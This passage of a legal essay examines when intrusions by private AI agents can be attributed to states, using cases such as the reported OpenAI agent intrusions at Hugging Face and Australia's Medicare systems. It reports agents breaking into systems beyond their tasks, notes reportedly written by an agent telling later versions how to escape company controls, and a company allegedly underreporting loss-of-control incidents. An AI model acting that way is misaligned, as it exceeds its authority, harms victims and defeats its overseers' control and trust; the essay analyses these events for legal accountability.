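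None of the published positions includes a legal duty to disclose the evidence behind a public accusation. Russia has said that governments should not blame a state publicly without supplying technical evidence, and Germany thinks that explaining an accusation makes it more legitimate. An Australian minister could therefore lawfully accuse another government over an AI intrusion without releasing the evidence. Even complete technical evidence, however, may not establish whether an AI agent's act is attributable to a state.

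### Which agent was it?

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine someone who lets an AI agent speed up their home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI calls because one of these AIs has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist. A log records one agent's model and build number, but nobody admits to running that agent, and the log entry could be false.

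The legal task is to connect the act to a human being or organisation, which the article calls "thin" identification. Identifying the model helps, but it does not show who operated it. If an intruder in Peru's tax office is a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the operator could be in Shanghai or in Lima. The article also points out that people who use AI agents have a reason to hide their connection to them, and that launching another agent is far easier than stealing a human identity.

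The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was an early real example of an attack by autonomous AI. According to YAC News' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face AI agent attack* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken in. OpenAI contacted the company as a concerned customer, then announced on 21 July that the agents were its own. About 1,200 agents had communicated on a makeshift message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack.

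Attribution to a state would not require telling those 700 agents apart, since one company ran them all. Telling agents apart becomes a serious problem when several operators' agents work together and only one operator is backed by a government. The victim would then have to find out which agents did the damage and who ran them, perhaps after the operators had deleted most of the agents.

### The records are in San Francisco

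Once Australia knows that the agent was OpenAI's, it needs evidence that is mostly held by OpenAI, including the agent's task and permissions, the record of its steps, and any earlier tests in which it had behaved the same way. Messages between the company and officials would matter most. Useful logs survived even though OpenAI was slow to find the Medicare intrusion, but an outsider may not be able to get them.

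American officials have had trouble getting such records from an American company. The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* reports that 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its files on the Hugging Face attack. They particularly wanted notes that an agent had reportedly written to tell later versions how to escape the company's controls. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena that defined the intrusion partly by the accounts OpenAI and Hugging Face had published, as of two dates in August. The investigators were starting from the companies' versions of events, and fixing the dates protected them if a company later edited its page.

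California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company withheld "detailed information about the full universe of incidents" (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 incidents, according to YAC News. The complaint says OpenAI responded to subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has been transparent, and points to a detailed technical report and a separate independent report that it commissioned.

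The complaint would be poor evidence before the International Court of Justice. In the Bosnian case, the Court gave no weight to the charges in the Yugoslavia tribunal's indictments, because they were only one side's allegations, but it treated the tribunal's findings after trial as highly persuasive. By analogy, a Californian judgment based on tested evidence could help a foreign government a great deal, while a settlement without agreed facts could be almost useless. The findings might be unfavourable to Australia, however, because California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents, which tends to suggest that no government was directing them.

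The Court also prefers records made at the time to material prepared for a dispute, and is cautious about evidence from a single source. OpenAI's logs should therefore count for more than its blog posts. OpenAI's admission that the Medicare agent was its own is credible partly because it was embarrassing. Its statement that nobody intended the break-in is more convenient for the company, so a court would want to see the logs before relying on it.

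If OpenAI refused to produce the records, Australia could not attribute the refusal to the United States, because it is no more attributable to that state than the conduct of OpenAI's agent is. Australia could, however, argue that the United States has any records California's attorney general has obtained, because the attorney general is an organ of the United States under Article 4. The Court can ask a state for documents and formally note a refusal, though Bosnia's experience suggests this may achieve little.

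### An order disguised as an accident

Even complete server logs from the victim may not show why an agent acted. Arbel and colleagues note that two AI systems can behave similarly while pursuing different goals. An agent that breaks into a ministry because it misjudged a research task may use the same commands in the same order as one sent by a spy. The evidence that would distinguish the two cases is outside these logs, and the victim usually doesn't have it.

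| Evidence | Suggests an accident | Suggests an order |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's task | Ordinary work, logged before the break-in | The task names the target, or someone has altered the log |
| Safeguards | The same settings as in similar runs | Someone removed them for this run |
| The stolen files | Nobody outside the company received them | Officials received or used them |
| After discovery | The company stopped the agent and told the victim | The agent kept running while its files were useful |
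| Messages and payments | No official had shown interest in the target | A request or payment concerned the target |

Everything publicly known about the Medicare case fits the middle column, except that OpenAI took 30 days to tell Australia, which looks more like ordinary corporate delay than espionage. But each real accident also makes it easier to believe the next false claim that something was an accident.

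Suppose Norway's intelligence service wants Iceland's negotiating papers on mackerel quotas. It asks a company in Bergen to run an agent with few safeguards on a routine task about North Atlantic fish stocks. The agent breaks into the systems of Iceland's fisheries ministry and takes the papers. When Iceland complains, the company publicly apologises and says the agent was misaligned.

Iceland could test this story by running the same model on the same task. If the agent broke into the ministry in 2 of 500 attempts (0.4%), and an agent ordered to get the papers would succeed half the time, the break-in would be 125 times more likely with an order than without one. Investigators who had initially put the chance of an order at one in a hundred should then raise it to about 56%. That would barely satisfy the balance of probabilities and would fall far short of being fully conclusive, and the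 starting figure is a guess. To run the test, Iceland would also need the model, its tools and its settings, all of which are in Bergen.

An intelligence service that wanted a break-in to look accidental would choose a task on which the model often breaks into computer systems. Iceland's test would then repeatedly reproduce the break-in, making an accident seem more plausible. To show otherwise, Iceland would need proof that someone knew about the tendency and used it, such as an earlier test report in an official's inbox or a witness from the company. It could also look at what Norway did next. If Norway's negotiators made an offer that matched Iceland's secret minimum to the tonne, that would be hard to explain as luck, and several supposed accidents in one year, all at ministries negotiating with Norway, would be even harder to explain.

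Chen and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether Iceland could use the logs if it broke into the Bergen company's servers to get them. The Chinese members would in principle exclude evidence that a state obtained illegally. The European members would let Iceland rely on the logs outside court but hold it responsible for how it got them. Precedent supports the European members, at least in court. In *Corfu Channel*, the judges condemned Britain for gathering evidence unlawfully but still relied on that evidence. Iceland could therefore use the logs to prove that Norway ordered the theft and still owe Norway reparation for its own break-in.

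## Would courts stretch the rules to reach a state?

Even a claimant with good evidence may be able to prove only that a government funded an AI company, or sheltered it after its agents caused harm. Neither fact meets the effective control test, so the claimant would have to persuade a court to loosen that test. Several courts have held states responsible for other people's conduct without asking whether the state controlled the particular operation. It is less clear how many of them changed the attribution rules to do so.

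### Room for special rules

Article 55 permits special rules on "the conditions for the existence of an internationally wrongful act". Attribution is one of those conditions, so states could agree on a separate attribution test for a single field, as Milanovic (2020) explains in *Special Rules of Attribution of Conduct in International Law*. The ICJ requires such a rule to be "clearly expressed".

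Milanovic looked for such rules in the law of armed conflict, the law on the use of force and European human rights law. He found few candidates, all of them disputed, and there might be none if the rules strictly had to be clearly expressed. Many apparent examples link people to states for some purpose other than responsibility. For instance, torture by a village police officer is an act of the state, even though the officer cannot bind the state to a treaty.

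States have not adopted a special attribution rule for AI, so a claimant would have to argue by analogy from fields where courts seem to have used a looser test.

### Northern Cyprus and Transnistria

Most of the support for a looser test comes from the European Court of Human Rights. The European Convention on Human Rights obliges each member state to secure rights to everyone within its "jurisdiction", which depends on whether the state controlled the victim or the place where the victim was. This is a separate question from attribution, which depends on whether the person who did the harm was acting for the state. For example, a murder committed by a private individual in Madrid takes place within Spain's jurisdiction but is not attributable to Spain.

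The Strasbourg court has often blurred this distinction. In *Loizidou* (1995 and 1996), a Greek Cypriot complained that she could not get to her property in northern Cyprus, which a breakaway administration governed with Turkish support. The court thought the number of Turkish troops made it obvious that Turkey had "effective overall control" of the area. It held Turkey responsible for the administration's policies and actions without asking whether Turkey controlled them in detail.

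That could mean either that the administration's acts were Turkey's own or that Turkey, having taken over the area, had failed in its own duty to secure people's rights there. The Yugoslavia tribunal took the first view when it cited *Loizidou* in support of its overall control test.

In *Cyprus v. Turkey* (2001), the Strasbourg court held Turkey responsible for a local administration that "survives by virtue of Turkish military and other support". It applied the same idea to Russia and Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova, in *Ilaşcu* (2004). Milanovic accepts that this could be a rule of attribution but thinks it is better understood as part of the test for jurisdiction, because it applies only where a state controls an area through a local body.

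*Catan* (2012) is the most attractive of these cases for someone harmed by a misaligned AI. Transnistria's authorities had closed schools that taught in the Latin alphabet. The court found no evidence that Russia had taken part in the policy or approved it, but held Russia responsible because it controlled the region. Russia had objected that holding it responsible on that basis was inconsistent with the ICJ's attribution tests. The court replied that it had never equated the test for jurisdiction with the test for responsibility. Milanovic calls this reply commendable but somewhat disingenuous, given the earlier cases. The reply still makes *Catan* hard to cite as a ruling on attribution.

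### The 2025 judgment on Ukraine

In *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights dealt with attribution much more directly. The case covered the fighting in eastern Ukraine from 2014, the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 in July 2014, and the first months of Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022.

Khachatryan (2025), in *The Judgment in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, explains that the judges treated jurisdiction and attribution as separate questions. They found that the separatists in Donetsk and Luhansk depended completely on Russian military, political and economic support, and were therefore de facto organs of Russia under Article 4 from 11 May 2014.

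The student article *Redefining Jurisdiction and State Responsibility in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* argues that this broadens the rules of attribution. That seems overstated, because complete dependence is the ICJ's own test and the evidence was strong. Senior Russian officers had held command positions in the separatist groups from the outset, and Russia had supplied large quantities of weapons and sent orders on strategy. But the Strasbourg judges may have applied the test less strictly than the ICJ would. One of their findings was only that Russia's political leaders had "significant influence" over the separatists' military strategy, whereas the ICJ had treated even limited independence as enough to defeat Bosnia's claim.

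In the part of the case about MH17, the Dutch government told the court that a Buk missile launcher working on its own could positively identify only its own side's military aircraft and labelled everything else, including airliners, as hostile. All 298 people on board died, and the judges found that the crew had fired without taking any measures to verify the target. Whether the crew were Russian soldiers or separatists did not affect attribution, because the conduct of both was attributable to Russia. This helps a claimant against a state that fields unreliable weapons or gives them to its proxies, but it doesn't make a private company a proxy.

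The larger change concerned jurisdiction. In 2021 the same court had held that the five-day war between Russia and Georgia in 2008 was too chaotic for Russia to have had jurisdiction over the fighting. After the invasion of Ukraine, the judges wrote that they "must reflect anew", and they held that Russia's planned attacks brought the victims within its jurisdiction. The invasion therefore led the judges, within a few years, to extend the Convention's protection to more victims, without expanding the class of people whose conduct counts as the state's.

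| Judgment | Did the state have jurisdiction? | Did the court attribute the local body's acts to it? |
|---|---|---|
| *Loizidou* (1996) | Yes | Unclear |
| *Cyprus v. Turkey* (2001) | Yes | Arguably |
| *Ilaşcu* (2004) | Yes | Unclear |
| *Catan* (2012) | Yes | Unclear, since the court relied on jurisdiction |
| *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025) | Yes | Yes, under Article 4 |

### Tolerated abuse and state-owned bodies

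The Strasbourg court has clearly departed from the Articles in a few less famous cases. In *El-Masri* (2012), Macedonian officials handed a German citizen to a CIA team, which abused him in front of them at Skopje airport. The court attributed the abuse to Macedonia because its authorities had acquiesced or connived in it. Milanovic accepts that this was attribution, although he would prefer to treat it as complicity.

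*El-Masri* might help a claimant if Dutch regulators learned that a company's agent was emptying Dutch patients' bank accounts and helped it continue, but it would not after an accident that no official knew about.

*V.K. v. Russia* (2017) concerned teachers who ill-treated children at a nursery school. The court attributed their conduct to Russia because the school provided a public service, had strong institutional and economic links to the state, and was left little independence by state regulation. The court later applied similar reasoning to a security company owned by a Ukrainian municipality. Milanovic criticises these judgments for improvising a test when the Articles already had one.

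A claimant could use that improvised test against a state-owned AI company that provides a public service. If a city owned a company whose AI tutor bullied nursery children, their parents would have a better chance at the European Court of Human Rights than under the Articles, where ownership alone proves very little. The test would not help Australia, because OpenAI was neither state-owned nor providing a public service.

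### A motorway in Pakistan

Investment tribunals have also been more flexible about control. Bayindir, a Turkish construction company, had a contract with Pakistan's National Highway Authority to build the M-1 motorway. The authority terminated the contract and expelled the company in 2001, and Bayindir eventually claimed $494.6 million plus interest.

The tribunal in *Bayindir v. Pakistan* (2009) refused to treat Pakistan's National Highway Authority as a state organ, because it had a separate legal personality. The tribunal also found that Article 5 did not apply. The authority could collect tolls and eject trespassers, but the tribunal was not persuaded that it had been using public powers when it dealt with Bayindir.

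Article 8 did apply. At a meeting on 12 April 2001, General Pervez Musharraf, who then ruled Pakistan, had cleared the authority's chairman to use its remedies under the contract, including termination. The tribunal found that each act Bayindir complained of was a direct consequence of a decision the government had expressly cleared.

The tribunal added that cases about foreign armed intervention or international crimes might require different levels of control. It said the approach in those cases was "not always adapted to the realities of international economic law" and should not prevent attribution if the facts of an investment dispute warranted it. That remark is the most useful part of the award for a claimant who wants a looser test. But Lexology reports that investment tribunals almost uniformly accept the Articles as authoritative, so the remark is probably best read as a flexible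 use of Article 8, not as a special rule. The facts were also fairly close to what the ICJ requires, because the head of the government had approved the specific decision.

Ghana might try to use *Bayindir* against the Netherlands, whose ministry had told the Rotterdam company to release its model despite a warning. Ghana would argue that the break-in at its customs database was a direct consequence of a release the Dutch government had cleared. The comparison is weak because corrupting customs records is not an ordinary step after releasing a model, in the way that calling in a builder's financial guarantees is after ending the contract.

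### Harbouring terrorists

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration proposed a much looser test, arguing that states that harbour terrorists are as guilty as the terrorists. Milanovic explains why lawyers took this argument seriously. Nearly every state accepted that the United States could lawfully use force in Afghanistan in self-defence. Yet the Taliban government had not instructed or controlled al-Qaeda in any real way, so the attacks were not Afghanistan's acts under the Articles. If only a state can commit the "armed attack" that triggers self-defence, the attacks must have been attributable to Afghanistan under some special rule about harbouring terrorists.

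The argument fails if a private group can commit an armed attack by itself, as a growing number of lawyers and states believe. The victim could then act against the group on the host state's territory without attributing anything to that state. Some opponents of this view have softened their position. In 2016, almost 250 scholars signed a plea against abusive claims of self-defence. They accepted that a host state's "substantial involvement" with a group might be enough to justify self-defence, but not its mere inability to stop the group.

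Milanovic doubts that harbouring will become a settled rule of attribution. It would be hard to explain why a state that shelters terrorists is treated as committing their attacks, while a state that shelters people committing genocide is responsible only for failing to stop them.

For AI, this debate matters more to the law on the use of force than to attribution. Suppose rogue agents in one country's data centres were crashing another country's passenger trains, and the host government refused to switch them off. The victim state might claim a right to disable the data centres in self-defence without claiming that the host had sent the agents. Reading files on a statistics portal is nowhere near an armed attack, so Australia could not use this argument.

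### Why the ICJ has not moved

The ICJ applied the effective control test in 1986, 2005 and 2007, and would not relax it even for the genocide at Srebrenica. Few AI disasters would give a court a stronger moral reason to relax the test.

The same court has heard part of the dispute over eastern Ukraine. Russia had not accepted the court's general jurisdiction, so in 2017 Ukraine sued under two treaties, one of them on terrorist financing. In 2024 the judges found that Russia had breached that treaty by failing to investigate alleged financing, but rejected Ukraine's other claims under it. They did not attribute the separatists' conduct to Russia. The outcome differs from Strasbourg's partly because the treaty is narrow, but it also fits the court's usual preference for ruling on a state's own omissions.

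Milanovic defends keeping a single set of rules because, if the control tests are too strict, they are too strict in every field. Special rules can also produce arbitrary results. Suppose the Rotterdam company's agent corrupts Ghana's customs records, and coolant from the company's data centre leaks into Belgian waters. Under a looser rule for AI alone, the Netherlands might have committed the first wrong but not the second, although its relationship with the company was the same in both cases. Above all, Milanovic thinks special rules are usually unnecessary because states already have duties to prevent private wrongdoing.

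He allows for an exception where those duties are missing or too weak, and this is probably the best argument for stretching the rules for AI. The United States does not accept that it has a general duty of due diligence in cyberspace. If a court agreed, a victim could be left with no claim against any state. But a court that disliked that result could more simply recognise the duty, as the ICJ did for mines in *Corfu Channel*, and leave the attribution rules alone.

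### What an AI accident has in common with these cases

In the European Court of Human Rights cases on control of foreign territory, a state held the territory with its own troops or through a local body that it kept in power. The state wanted the local body to succeed and usually supported it for years. Russia, for example, supplied artillery when the separatists it backed said they would otherwise lose ground.

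The Medicare case has none of these features. OpenAI governs no territory, and the intrusion served no known American policy. Stone reports that OpenAI's review of its agents' past activity also found attempted intrusions at US government sites. An American proxy is very unlikely to have attempted those, although they do not prove that nobody directed the Medicare agent.

Australia could not attribute OpenAI's conduct to the United States just by showing that OpenAI works from territory the United States controls completely. Every state controls its own territory, and if that were enough, every burglary in California would be an act of the United States. The idea of a body that survives through state support would help little, even if a government had rescued an AI laboratory from bankruptcy and paid for all its electricity, because the Strasbourg court has used that idea only for bodies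 that run an area under the supporting state's control.

An AI case could more closely resemble the precedents if a government sponsored the harm for long enough. Suppose a state let a company's AI agents disrupt a neighbour's ports for six years, gave them free computing power, and had its officers choose their targets. A court could attribute that conduct to the state under the existing rules. Courts would need a looser rule for cases where the state had little to do with the harm, but those cases have the least in common with the precedents.

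### Who could hear the claim?

A court can loosen a test only if it has a case to decide. The ICJ needs both states' consent, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, during its dispute with Nicaragua. Australia would need either American agreement to a hearing or a treaty, accepted by both states, that sends disputes to the court. If it relied on a treaty, it would have to fit its complaint to what the treaty covers, as Ukraine had to.

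State immunity makes national courts an unlikely alternative. Australia's Foreign States Immunities Act allows some claims for death, injury or damage to tangible property, but only if the act or omission took place in Australia. Files are not tangible property, and any failure by American regulators would have happened in the United States. A state keeps its immunity even when the wrong is grave. In 2012 the ICJ held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting Italian courts hear claims over Nazi war crimes.

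Suing the American government in its own courts would be difficult too. Federal law lets people sue over some negligence by federal employees, but excludes claims arising in a foreign country. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that this exclusion bars claims for injuries suffered abroad, even if the negligence took place in the United States.

The Strasbourg court can't hear a claim against the United States, and even a claim against a European state faces a serious obstacle if the harm occurred abroad. Suppose a French company's AI agent shuts down much of Switzerland's power grid in January, and 900 people die. Their families would first have to show that the victims were within France's jurisdiction.

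The European Court of Human Rights held in *Banković*, a case about a NATO air strike on Yugoslavia, that merely causing harm abroad does not create jurisdiction. It has since recognised several exceptions, such as custody and close-range killings. The 2025 judgment added planned military attacks, but that exception would not cover an accident. In 2024 the court also refused to hear young Portuguese applicants' climate claims against 32 other countries, because those countries' emissions did not bring the applicants within their jurisdiction. So although the court has the most flexible record on control, it would probably dismiss the Swiss families' case before reaching attribution.

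Investment tribunals hear claims by foreign investors against the state where they invested. A foreign builder harmed by a state-owned AI company might be able to bring such a claim, but Australia cannot because it is not an investor.

A claimant who wins may still not be paid. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Q&A* (2025), Russia said in its last official communication to the court that it would not enforce the court's judgments or pay damages from 16 March 2022. Most uses of the attribution rules take place outside court, as Milanovic notes, so how governments behave after an incident matters a great deal.

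### How governments responded in 2026

Australia dealt with the Medicare intrusion as a matter between itself and OpenAI. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said authorities had raised concerns about the delay with the company, and that the impact was "relatively minor". Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reports that a taskforce would consider whether Australian law was still adequate and whether OpenAI could be criminally charged.

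A prosecution would have its own difficulties. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), pointed to the federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data. An AI agent cannot legally have intent or knowledge, so a prosecutor would have to prove that whoever deployed it had them. Hattie thought that would be very difficult if the agent did something its operator neither directed nor foresaw.

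The government also planned new laws, expected in 2027, that may require AI companies to report security breaches, and the incident increased scrutiny of Australia's technology relations with the United States (The Straits Times, *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system*, 2026). By November the plans included a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). OpenAI set up an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026).

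None of these steps invoked the responsibility of the United States. Under Article 43, an injured state does that by notifying the other state of its claim, and a complaint to OpenAI's chief executive does not notify the United States. Australia has not lost the right to make a claim. Under Article 45, it would lose that right by validly waiving the claim or by conduct that amounts to accepting that the claim has lapsed, and spending a few months pursuing the company is neither.

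American authorities also subpoenaed the company over the Hugging Face attack, and California sued it. These were domestic actions, so they show little about how one country would treat another.

Australia's restraint probably reflects a mix of its alliance with the United States, the small harm and the weak legal case. One incident does not create customary international law, but if governments keep treating such intrusions as the company's wrongdoing, a later claimant will find it harder to argue that states accept a looser rule for AI.

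### After a catastrophe

There are two plausible forecasts of what judges would do if a private AI killed hundreds or thousands of people abroad.

Courts might widen attribution. The European Court of Human Rights changed its approach to jurisdiction after the invasion of Ukraine, and Khachatryan thinks the resulting judgment could shape the law for years, as *Nicaragua* did. *State Responsibility in Crisis* (Allinson 2026) introduces an academic symposium on whether lawyers can extend the Articles or need to rethink responsibility more fundamentally, and lists AI-supported systems among the things the rules were not designed for. Courts would also face practical pressure to reach the state, because it would still be solvent if a company that had caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage went bankrupt.

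Courts might instead leave the attribution rules alone and rely on the state's failure to prevent the harm. The ICJ did this in its judgment on the Srebrenica genocide and took a similar approach to private emitters in its climate opinion. The European Court of Human Rights did much the same when it held Azerbaijan responsible for freeing a murderer but not for the murder. This option lets judges avoid deciding whether a machine can act for a state, and it avoids a precedent that would make governments responsible for every company they support.

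The second forecast seems more likely, mainly because judges would rarely need a wider attribution rule. If French officials had ignored two warnings from the company's engineers before the Swiss blackout, a court with jurisdiction could hold France responsible for ignoring them, and could award full compensation if causation was certain enough. A wider rule would matter most if France had received no warning and had regulated the company carefully, but had still failed to stop the agent. Few judges would want to rewrite the law to hold a government responsible in those circumstances.

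Judges who wanted to help a claimant could infer facts in the claimant's favour rather than stretch the rules. The European Court of Human Rights counted Russia's silence against it in the Litvinenko case, and in the Ukraine case it noted that Russia had offered no account of its military decisions. If France refused to produce its correspondence with the company, a sympathetic court might infer that officials had known about the danger, or even that they had chosen the target. It could then hold France responsible under the existing tests.

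## Which new rules would make states answer for private AI?

If courts leave the attribution rules as they are, states themselves would have to agree on a new rule for private AI. Article 55 allows this. States have already written special rules for two kinds of risky private venture outside any state's territory, spaceflight and deep-sea mining, and the rules for spaceflight are much stricter.

### Private companies in space

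Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes a state responsible for its "national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. The state must authorise what its companies do there and continually supervise them. Many space lawyers read this as a special attribution rule, under which a company's conduct in orbit counts as the state's even if no official ordered or controlled it. Others see only a strict duty to supervise. On the first reading, Japan could treat a Colorado company's satellite manoeuvre as an act of the United States without relying on Article 5 or 8, but it would still have to show that the manoeuvre breached an obligation.

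The 1972 Liability Convention removes even that requirement for damage on the ground. It makes a launching state "absolutely liable", so the victim need not prove fault. A state is a launching state if it launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility. If part of a private rocket launched from Florida fell on a Moroccan farm, Morocco would have to prove only the damage and where the rocket came from. But when one satellite damages another in orbit, the claimant must prove fault.

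The best-known claim concerns Cosmos 954, a Soviet surveillance satellite with a nuclear reactor. It broke up over northern Canada in January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris across a huge, thinly populated area. Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and clean-up, claimed about C$6 million, and accepted C$3 million in 1981. The Soviet Union paid without admitting liability. The satellite belonged to the Soviet state, so the case did not test the rule on private operators. The settlement also left open whether cleaning up empty land counts as repairing "damage", which the Convention defines as death, injury, harm to health, or loss of or damage to property.

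That gap would matter for AI, because investigation and clean-up are often the main costs of an intrusion. If a treaty on AI agents copied the Liability Convention, Australia would get no compensation for having its files read. It could recover the cost of its staff's time only if a tribunal took a generous view of claims like Canada's. In the hypothetical Swiss blackout, by contrast, Switzerland could claim for all 900 deaths without showing that French officials had ignored a warning about the company's agent.

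### Why governments accepted the space rules

The rule making states responsible for their companies' activities in space was a compromise. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for states, while the United States wanted to leave room for companies such as AT&T, whose Telstar satellite flew in 1962. States have no similar bargain to strike over AI, because private companies already build the leading systems and don't need a treaty to allow it.

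Launches were also rare and conspicuous, and a government could easily stop one by refusing a licence. The two main space powers were exposed to each other's debris, and each could expect the damage to be infrequent and local. People under a falling satellite had accepted none of the risk and could do little to protect themselves. Governments could also pass on much of the cost. American law requires licensed launch companies to insure against claims by third parties, and the government may cover part of any excess if Congress provides the money.

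AI has some of these features. The victims are often bystanders, a few companies in a few countries build the most capable models, and a government could require a licence before a company trains or releases one. The United States and China are exposed to each other's AI agents, much as the space powers were exposed to each other's satellites.

But one company can run thousands of agents in a day, and an agent's operator may be impossible to trace. If someone in Lima uses a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download, to break into Peru's tax office, it is unclear which country should count as the launching state. Holding China responsible for every use of the model would be far harsher than the space rule. The analogy works best for a powerful model that stays on its developer's own servers, and the Medicare agent came close to that case.

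### The milder rule for the deep seabed

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company can mine the seabed beyond national waters only if a state sponsors it. Nauru, a Pacific island state sponsoring one such company, worried that it could not afford the damages if something went wrong. Its questions led to a 2011 advisory opinion from the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea.

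The Chamber limited a sponsoring state's liability to the state's own failures. The state must exercise due diligence over the company and meet some direct duties, such as taking a precautionary approach. It is liable only if a breach of one of these duties causes damage, and the claimant must prove the causal link. If the state did everything required and the company cannot pay, the victims may get nothing, so the Chamber suggested a trust fund to compensate them. It also held developing countries to broadly the same standard as rich ones, because companies might otherwise look for sponsors with lax rules.

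A seabed-style treaty for AI would help claimants in one respect, because the United States could not deny a duty of due diligence that it had accepted in a treaty. The treaty could also list the required steps, such as testing models and reviewing agents' activity. But a careful government would still owe nothing when its tests missed misalignment, and only the company would have to pay. The Chamber's worry about lenient sponsors also applies to AI, since developers can put data centres in many countries.

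### Four ways to link an agent to a state

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states design their AI agents to carry out instructions except where doing so would break a designated treaty. A capable agent might try to get around this by reasoning that the treaty binds states and so does not apply to an agent that is neither a state nor an official part of one. Private companies could make much the same argument about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

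The article compares four ways of settling the agent's legal position.

| Legal construction | Who would answer for the harm | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A new treaty on liability for AI, or for state-owned objects generally | The state, on the treaty's terms | Slow to negotiate |
| International legal personality for the agent | The agent, at least in part | Separates the agent from the state, and even companies generally lack this status |
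| Personality in national law, with the agent treated as an organ or empowered body | The deploying state, under Article 4 or 5 | Governments would have to change their own law |
| No personality, with the agent's conduct attributed under the existing Articles | The deploying state | The Articles' drafters had human beings in mind |

For the new treaty, the article quotes Pacholska's suggestion that states could borrow from national laws that make owners strictly liable for damage by their animals. The comparison has some appeal, because a dog's owner is liable for a bite whatever the dog intended. But the article's preferred option is the last one, an "evolutive" reading, which lets the meaning of an old text develop as circumstances change.

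The textual argument relies on the Commentary's requirement that an act of the state involve "some action or omission" by a human being or group. The word "some" allows a machine to do the rest, provided that people deployed or instructed it. The article also argues that an agent running on a state's computers could satisfy the complete dependence test, because it cannot operate without the state's computing power. A state that sets an agent's goals and can stop it at any time may also have effective control over it.

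The article argues that a state can still control an AI agent that ignores its wishes, because it can switch the agent off in the middle of an operation, whereas it can usually only deter a militia from misbehaving by threatening to withdraw support later. The argument is a good one while the agent stays on the ministry's servers. It fails for the fuel-scheduling agent once copies of it are running in a foreign data centre, where the ministry doesn't supply the power and can't switch them off. Claimants rarely need the argument anyway, because Article 4 already covers a ministry that runs its own agent.

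The article also suggests that states could use a treaty to adopt their agents' conduct in advance under Article 11. It leaves open whether a state can adopt conduct that has not happened yet. A clause expressly attributing the conduct of named models to a state would avoid that question.

All of this concerns AI that states deploy, so the preferred reading would not attribute the Medicare intrusion to the United States. For private agents, the article briefly suggests other treaty terms. States could promise to make companies align their models with the treaty, or run monitoring agents to police private ones. Most ambitiously, a treaty could make each party responsible for any violation by any AI agent operating from its territory. This rule would be close to Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty and would cover a private developer's misaligned AI no matter how careful the government had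 been. If Australia and the United States had joined such a treaty, and it banned intrusions into government systems, Australia would only have had to show that the agent operated from the United States.

### War torts

Rebecca Crootof proposed another form of state liability in *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016). War crimes generally require a guilty mind, but an autonomous weapon can kill civilians without anyone having acted wilfully. Crootof therefore borrows from tort law, the part of national law that makes people pay for harm they cause even if they committed no crime. The state that fielded the weapon would pay for serious violations of the law of war, and only people who acted wilfully would be prosecuted.

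In *War Torts* (2022), Crootof extended the idea to civilian harm in armed conflict, including harm from lawful attacks. Under existing law, a state owes reparation only for wrongful acts, so if its army bombs a lawful target and kills ten civilians nearby within the limits of proportionality, it owes their families nothing. Under the 2022 proposal, the state would pay the families, and nobody would have to prove a breach.

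The scheme would cover a private developer's AI only if a state used it in war. If an army bought a company's targeting model and the model's misalignment led to a strike on a market, the army's state would pay and could try to recover the money from the company under their contract. If the same company's research agent crashed a hospital network in peacetime, the scheme would not apply. The reasoning could extend to that case, because the hospital's patients are as blameless as the people in the market. But an army chooses to impose the risks of war on civilians, which is a stronger reason to make its state pay than a company being based in that state.

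### Attribution through carelessness

Luke Chircop's *A Due Diligence Standard of Attribution in Cyberspace* (2018) proposes that if a state fails to take reasonable steps against private hackers, the hacking itself should count as the state's own act.

The difference would matter most for compensation. In the Rotterdam example, existing law would let Ghana complain that the Dutch ministry had ordered the model's release despite a warning, but Ghana would have to prove that a more careful decision would have saved its customs records. If the break-in were itself an act of the Netherlands, Ghana would only have to prove what the break-in had destroyed. This lighter burden would be an advantage, since Bosnia received no compensation over Srebrenica after failing to prove causation.

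The standard would cover a private developer's misaligned AI only if the developer's government had been careless, so it would not help Ghana against a government that had tested and monitored the model properly. It also presupposes an agreed standard of care, so the dispute over due diligence in cyberspace would become a dispute over attribution. Finally, it treats a government that regulates laxly the same as one that sends hackers into another country's ministry, which is a much more serious wrong.

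### Compensation without attribution

A treaty could also guarantee compensation for victims without deciding whose act caused the harm. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) looks for models in nuclear power, vaccine injury schemes, finance and environmental law. The transferable ideas include strict liability, shared compensation funds, and channelling, which directs all claims to one party so that victims need not work out who in a long supply chain was at fault.

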